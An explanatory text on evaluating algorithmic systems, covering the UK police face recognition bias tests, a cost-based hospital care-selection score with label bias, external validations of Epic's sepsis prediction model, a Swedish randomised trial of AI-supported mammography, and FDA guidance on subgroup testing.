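The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan, made by the German company Cognitec. The 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. The test used about ten photographs of each volunteer, some in the style of a custody picture and the rest taken indoors and outdoors with ordinary cameras and phones.

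The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. The testers added one custody-style picture of each volunteer and ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other photographs. They then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own picture removed from the gallery, so that any match was false.

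Without a threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for a difference between groups. With thresholds, the groups came apart:

| Group (number of people) | True positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| White (168) | 91.3% | 0.04% (0.04) |
| Asian (98) | 97.9% | 4.0% (1.1) |
| Black (111) | 86.9% | 5.5% (1.5) |
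| White women (82) | 92.1% | 0.1% (0.1) |
| White men (86) | 90.5% | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Asian women (53) | 96.9% | 3.0% (0.9) |
| Asian men (45) | 99.0% | 5.3% (2.2) |
| Black women (60) | 90.1% | 9.9% (2.6) |
| Black men (51) | 83.0% | 0.4% (0.3) |

The laboratory published standard errors rather than confidence intervals. Two standard errors either side of each estimate gives a range of about 2% to 6% for Asian subjects, 2.5% to 8.5% for Black subjects and 5% to 15% for Black women.

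These ranges are wide because photographs of the same person are not independent tests. The 60 Black women account for roughly 590 searches, and if those were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The laboratory's figure is 2.6, probably because a woman who resembles somebody in the gallery resembles that person in several of her pictures. The 590 searches therefore give an estimate about as precise as 130 searches, each for a different woman, would give.

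The rate for white subjects is based on even less evidence. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which happens when one person accounts for all the errors, and the breakdown by sex shows that this person was a woman. Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, but the rate for white women in that comparison comes from this one person. One error in about 800 searches is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.7%, which would reduce the ratio to about 14.

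A difference as large as the one between white subjects and the others would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. At a threshold of 0.75, where errors are common enough to compare, the error rate is 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a ratio of 12.

A false match in a police search mostly affects the person whose custody picture comes up, who may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore also worked out how often each group would supply the top false candidate if the demographic mix of the probes matched national arrest figures. In those figures, white men make up 69% of the six groups and Black women 1%. With no threshold, white men supplied 47% of the false candidates and Black women 4%. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 29% and 9%. Part of this disparity comes from the test gallery, which held as many Black women as white men. But the comparison also shows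 that a higher threshold reduces false candidates much more in some groups than in others, although it reduces them in every group.

### A threshold raised and lowered

The Home Office added the face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to its *Summary* (2025). Police forces now run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to reconstruct what officials knew. In 2022 the Home Office tested the upgraded algorithm and found that it produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the National Physical Laboratory's findings. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly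 reduced the bias. Forces complained, and the following month the council reversed the order. The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report.

The forces complained that the higher threshold gave them fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. No published figure shows how many of the lost matches were correct, so it is unclear whether the forces were right to object. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only 7% of the correct matches. If real searches behave similarly, most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, and the forces lost few useful leads. But CCTV pictures may be so poor that even correct matches get low scores, in which case the forces lost real suspects. Police could have investigated this by checking a sample of the lost matches against case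 outcomes.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The Home Office says that the algorithm favours some groups "in a limited set of circumstances" and that people make every decision. A trained operator looks at each candidate, an investigating officer then checks any match, and both must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

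Four police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, wrote in a statement from their association, APCC (2025), that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" and that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

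Human review is a safeguard, but it misses many errors. Grother (2026), the scientist who leads NIST's face tests, cites a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues in the talk *Face Recognition*. Participants had to find a target face in lists of eight candidates that an algorithm had picked from passport photographs. They got more than half of the adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is harder than comparing two random faces because the algorithm picks candidates who look like the person in the photo being searched. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition errors by March 2026, mostly of Black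 people.

### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

The practice of testing combinations of groups owes much to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces as male or female. Their 1,270 photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries, whom they sorted by sex and skin shade. The programs misclassified 6% to 12% of faces overall, including fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

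Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the result did not show that face searches had the same fault. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers for differences between groups. *Gender Shades* prompted the study, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. In searches of a large gallery, African American women had the highest false positive rates, although NIST stressed that some algorithms did not show this gap.

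The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera set for people of average height catches tall and short people at an angle. Better photography helps with both. False matches occur even between flawless portraits, because the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others, possibly because its developers trained it on too few faces from those groups. In the 2019 study, some algorithms from Asian developers had no large gap in false match rates between Asian and white faces, which fits that explanation.

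Error rates still differ widely between groups in some current products. In June 2026, Grother presented results for one algorithm that compares pairs of photographs, using the same threshold for everybody. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, but one in 1,550 pairs of men born in Ghana, a 15-fold difference. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) that such differences persisted in NIST's latest results.

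NIST gives examples of how different products performed when searching a gallery, with results for eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. One product's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another's was about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. In the most even example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a product whose error rates differ less between groups.

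NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. If nearly all false matches are between women in the same group, dividing each group's rate by its number of women in the gallery reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

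### How many faces a test needs

Testers must decide which groups to compare before they collect any photographs. In the Police National Database test, a comparison by ethnicity alone would have shown similar error rates for Black and Asian subjects, at 5.5% and 4.0%. A comparison by sex alone would have shown 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Only a comparison by both ethnicity and sex shows that the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

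The rate also varied with age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory did not combine age with ethnicity and sex, so it reported no rate for Black women in their twenties, which could be well above 9.9%. Adding four age bands would have made 24 groups averaging 16 people each, too few for a useful estimate.

The number of searches needed to detect a difference between two groups is roughly

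n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true error rates and n is the number of independent searches in each group. As in the formula for test miles, the constants set a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies this to tenfold differences. Its last column assumes that ten photographs of one person are worth 2.2 independent searches, as they were for the Black women in the laboratory's test.

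| True false positive rates | Independent searches per group | People per group, with ten photographs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 97 | 44 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1,060 | 480 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 10,700 | 4,800 |

The formula gives numbers that are slightly too low for very rare errors, so these are minimums. Adding people helps much more than adding photographs of the same people.

With 45 to 86 people in each group, the National Physical Laboratory could detect a tenfold difference between rates of 1% and 10%, but not between 0.1% and 1%. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women and men. The laboratory judged the differences at this setting too small to be statistically significant. Under its criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant. A smaller test therefore makes a system more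 likely to pass, because the fewer people a tester recruits, the larger a difference has to be to reach significance. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough people to rule out anything larger.

### From the laboratory to the street

The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. CCTV probes are often far worse, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for them. Grother shows that very small or sharply angled pictures can increase false matches as well as missed ones. Scottish police searched the database with 3,813 images from CCTV, crime scenes and similar sources in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. About 2% led to a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police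 facial recognition matches*.

Testers cannot simply use old CCTV probe images, because often nobody knows for certain who is in them. They can instead film volunteers with street cameras, or degrade good photographs step by step and report each group's error rates at every step.

Ageing can also cause errors. The test photographs all date from 2022, while a custody picture can be many years old. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens.

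The size of the gallery matters even more. Most programs compare the probe with each stored face separately. If m is the chance that one such comparison gives a false match, NIST calculates the false positive rate for a gallery of N faces as

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ,

which is close to N × m as long as the result is small. The Police National Database has about 105 times as many images as the test gallery. With the same mix of people and a threshold of 0.8, the 0.1% rate for white women would grow to about 10%, and a false match for a Black woman who is not in the database would be almost certain.

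But the police database has a different mix of groups from the test gallery, and most false candidates come from the same group as the person in the probe. If the database resembles the arrest figures, it has about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test gallery had, and more than 400 times as many of white men. The gap in error rates between these groups could then be much smaller in real searches than in the test. The laboratory measured how well the algorithm distinguishes people within each group. Testers would have to search the real database to find out how often real searches go wrong, and for whom.

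### The replacement and the planned law

In 2020, Cognitec released the version that police use, and it has updated the algorithm several times since, as Biometric Update points out. The Home Office decided to buy a different algorithm, made by the French company Idemia. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), testers ran the same searches with the same volunteers. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

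At lower thresholds, some differences reappeared. With the threshold at 2,010, where 5% of searches for absent people gave a false match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences among the six groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and the rates were still far more even than the old algorithm's. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also claims first place in NIST's August 2026 searches of 12 million police photographs, and a top-tier result for false-positive fairness, though for a newer version than the one the laboratory tested.

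In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test doesn't prove that much. By the zero-failure bound, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.08%, even if every search counts as independent. In a gallery 105 times as large, that rate could rise to 8%. The testers also found the perfect range of thresholds from this test's scores, so a fair check of that range requires new faces.

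Forces can adopt the new algorithm from 2027. The Home Office had expected it to be in operation in 2026.

The same announcement set out plans for a new law. An independent watchdog would oversee police use of face recognition and similar technologies, and could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The watchdog would take over and extend the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Police could use only technologies that had passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a statutory code of practice would set detailed standards. The plans follow a public consultation that closed in February 2026, and Parliament has yet to pass the law. The announcement does not specify how many people a bias test must include, how poor the test pictures should be, or how large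 a gap between groups is acceptable.

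## Two hospital prediction tools: the wrong target and the wrong population

The people who tested the police software knew who was in every photograph, so they could tell a correct match from a false one. Hospitals seldom know so exactly what is wrong with their patients. They have records of what doctors suspected, ordered and charged for, and a model can predict those records well without predicting illness well. Two widely used American tools had this problem. One chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The other was meant to give early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it did much worse in an independent test than its maker had reported.

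### A score based on cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used.

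Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works, but this team had the model's scores, the data used to calculate them, the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model scored each patient on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

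The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average at each level of the score. If a bank's model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. The first two rows of the table show that the cost score was calibrated in nearly the same way for Black and white patients. But the last row shows that Black patients who had just reached the threshold for automatic selection had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes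 and worse kidney function.

The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and more dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on the likely reasons, which include poor transport, too little time for appointments because of work or childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

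This is label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome that a model is trained and tested to predict. The costs were correct, but the hospital was using them to measure need for care, and they understated Black patients' need.

### Why more test data would not have helped

Suppose, with invented figures, that a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly would therefore rank them as equally in need. Its error rate would be zero even if the developers tested it on every patient in the country.

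In symbols, the developers' test checks whether

E[cost | score, Black] = E[cost | score, white],

where E means the average for patients of that group with that score. The programme needs a different equation to hold:

E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, white].

A larger test set checks the first equation more precisely but provides no information about the second. Calculating error rates for each group, which exposed the fault in the police software, would not have revealed the problem either, because the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. A test at another hospital would also have missed it if that hospital spent less on its Black patients.

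The test that did find the problem compared the score with an outcome the model had not been trained to predict. To design such a test, someone has to ask what the score is for and find a separate way to measure that. Few people in the industry were asking that question, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

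The second measure is also imperfect, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. The records may therefore miss illnesses in patients who see doctors less often. If so, the true gap was larger than 4.8 to 3.8.

### Replacing cost with illness

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. They first simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, with sicker Black patients just below it, until there was no difference in health left. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity, but a better model would probably not select that many Black patients, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and never moved a sick white patient up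 from below the cutoff.

For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
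| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differed by only a few points on the usual performance measures, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

The doctors who reviewed the referrals did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted illness would have made it 29.2%.

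The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than the white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This fairly easy repair reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

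Other researchers want to detect such problems in the data before anyone deploys a model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues propose a measure based on learning curves, which track how a model improves as it gets more training data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which built a sepsis warning tool into it. The original version was a formula much like the loan score, with a weight for each input. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The tool calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every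 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool before an independent team published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

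The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The patient with 8 outscores all three, and the patient with 4 outscores two of them, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

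The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. They also found poor calibration. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

Staff see alerts, not an AUC, so the team also assessed how the tool would perform with an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches.

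| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

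Doctors were already finding many of the cases themselves. Of the patients the model missed, 60% still got antibiotics in time. The model did flag 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but only one alert in 38 was useful in this way.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also argued that the 183 patients were the ones the model was meant to find. According to TechTarget, Epic added that customers could see the full formula.

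The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, because later versions that hospitals trained on their own records have done better.

In September 2021, Epic also drew attention to an independent study in which the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Epic, 2021). But pooled results support the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and reported a pooled AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between the studies' results. Across published tests, the AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly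 worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought hospitals and patients needed a different definition. The original sepsis model thus had a label problem too, so the change of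 hospital does not explain all of the fall to 0.63.

The inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model reads. A model can then score highly by noticing the orders, like the skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink. A later Michigan study measured the effect on about 77,000 adult patients. The results appear in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024):

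| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, throughout the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

All three figures describe the same model at the same hospital. The first looks excellent, but it includes predictions made after doctors had started treating the patient. A warning is useful only before treatment starts, and the original model's predictions from that period were barely better than chance.

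### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested the new version in the emergency department of one US hospital and found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old version. The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To make the systems comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

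| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. It also mostly passed the test that the original had failed. Its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers kept only the predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

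The exclusions in the fifth row weaken these results. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, which is 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed.

The study also found no differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. But its definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it left out patients whom doctors never treated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the comparison would not show it, just as comparing costs did not show the illness gap.

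### Different patients and different records

Even after local tuning, the model worked better at some hospitals than others. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, which treat sicker patients and see more sepsis that begins late in a hospital stay. Wong and colleagues think these cases are harder to predict than infections patients already have when they arrive.

The mix of patients alone can change a model's AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy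 to tell apart from very ill patients. A hospital that admitted a larger share of its patients would get a lower AUC from the same model.

The frequency of sepsis also affects how many alerts are correct. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert) and π the share of patients with sepsis, then

share of alerts that are correct = sπ/[sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

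At Emory, sensitivity (s) was 60% and specificity (c) was 94%. With those values, 29% of alerts are correct if 4% of patients have sepsis, but only 9% are correct if 1% do. Staff at a hospital with the lower rate would see about ten false alarms for every correct alert and might start to ignore the alerts.

A single hospital's patients also change over time, which is a form of distribution shift. When COVID-19 reached the United States, sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients (described in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

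Hospitals also record data differently. Singh notes that hospitals, and even departments within them, bill for sepsis in different ways, so a model trained on billing codes learns the practices of particular billing offices. Hospitals also vary in how quickly they take and process blood counts, so the same illness can produce a complete record at one hospital and gaps at another. These differences make it unsafe to copy a threshold from one hospital to another. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases, but Michigan had to lower it to 14 to catch the same share.

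Local training deals with some of these differences, but it creates a separate model at each organisation. Because of underspecification, a good test result for one model is limited evidence about another, so every hospital has to test its own model.

### Silent running in the hospital

Medical researchers test prediction models in stages. They start with a retrospective test on old records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, then move on to external validation. Before letting a model influence care, they can run it silently, meaning it scores real patients as they arrive but the people treating them don't see the scores.

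Mass General Brigham tested Epic's revised model on its own patients before deciding whether to adopt it. Its staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Dutta and colleagues then compared the stored scores with patients' outcomes in 198,494 encounters.

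With a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before they met the definition. But 21% of all encounters reached that threshold, and only 11% of those involved sepsis. No more than half the alerts were correct at any threshold. The scores were also poorly calibrated, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

The researchers judged the same scores by three official definitions of sepsis:

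| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and the training of this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Sepsis has no agreed definition to serve as a test oracle, and the AUC varied almost as much between definitions as it did between the four health systems in the other study. Anyone comparing two sepsis models therefore needs to check that their developers used the same definition.

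Silent running avoids a bias that can affect tests of a model already in use. Live alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to meet the definition, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk in their study of the four health systems, where the alerts were live, but thought the effect was small because sepsis rates had not changed and all four had already been using alerts from the old model.

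The method has the same limit as running driving software in the background while a person drives. Dutta and colleagues could see that a warning would have come 3.4 hours early, but not whether a nurse would have acted on it or whether the patient would have done better. They found only one study that suggested Epic's model had improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis at a hospital fell by 44% after it introduced alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no additional patients had survived.

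### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers can test whether a tool improves care by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. The two groups then differ otherwise only by chance, even in things nobody has recorded. The largest such trial in cancer screening took place at four sites in Sweden, and its full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

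Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first rated each X-ray. One radiologist read those rated low-risk, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested radiologists and software working together.

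The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. This is a good outcome for testing AI because it doesn't use the radiologists' own readings as the oracle. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed still counts if doctors diagnose it within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
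| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small, by the formula used earlier for comparing two error rates.

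The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives if they are dangerous, but some may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help settle this.

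In an earlier analysis of the same trial, AI support also reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%. Even if the extra cancers turn out to matter little, a health service could get results at least about as good with far less radiologist time.

The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't be used to check whether the system works equally well for different ethnic groups. A randomised trial gives much stronger evidence about the average patient than the other methods, but its results may not apply to patients outside the trial and can hide differences between groups.

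### US guidance on medical devices

The Michigan team blamed the rapid spread of sepsis models partly on loose federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has since issued more guidance on AI, but the guidance is not binding and covers only software that counts as a medical device.

The FDA's main document on subgroup testing is a January 2025 draft about the whole life cycle of AI devices. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to report how well a device works for relevant groups of patients as well as overall. The FDA has placed the final version on its "B-list", the lower of two priority groups for new guidance. In October 2026 it included AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 financial year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Reporting by subgroup would expose a fault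 like the one in the police software, but it would expose a fault like the cost score's only if the manufacturer also checked the label against a separate measure of health.

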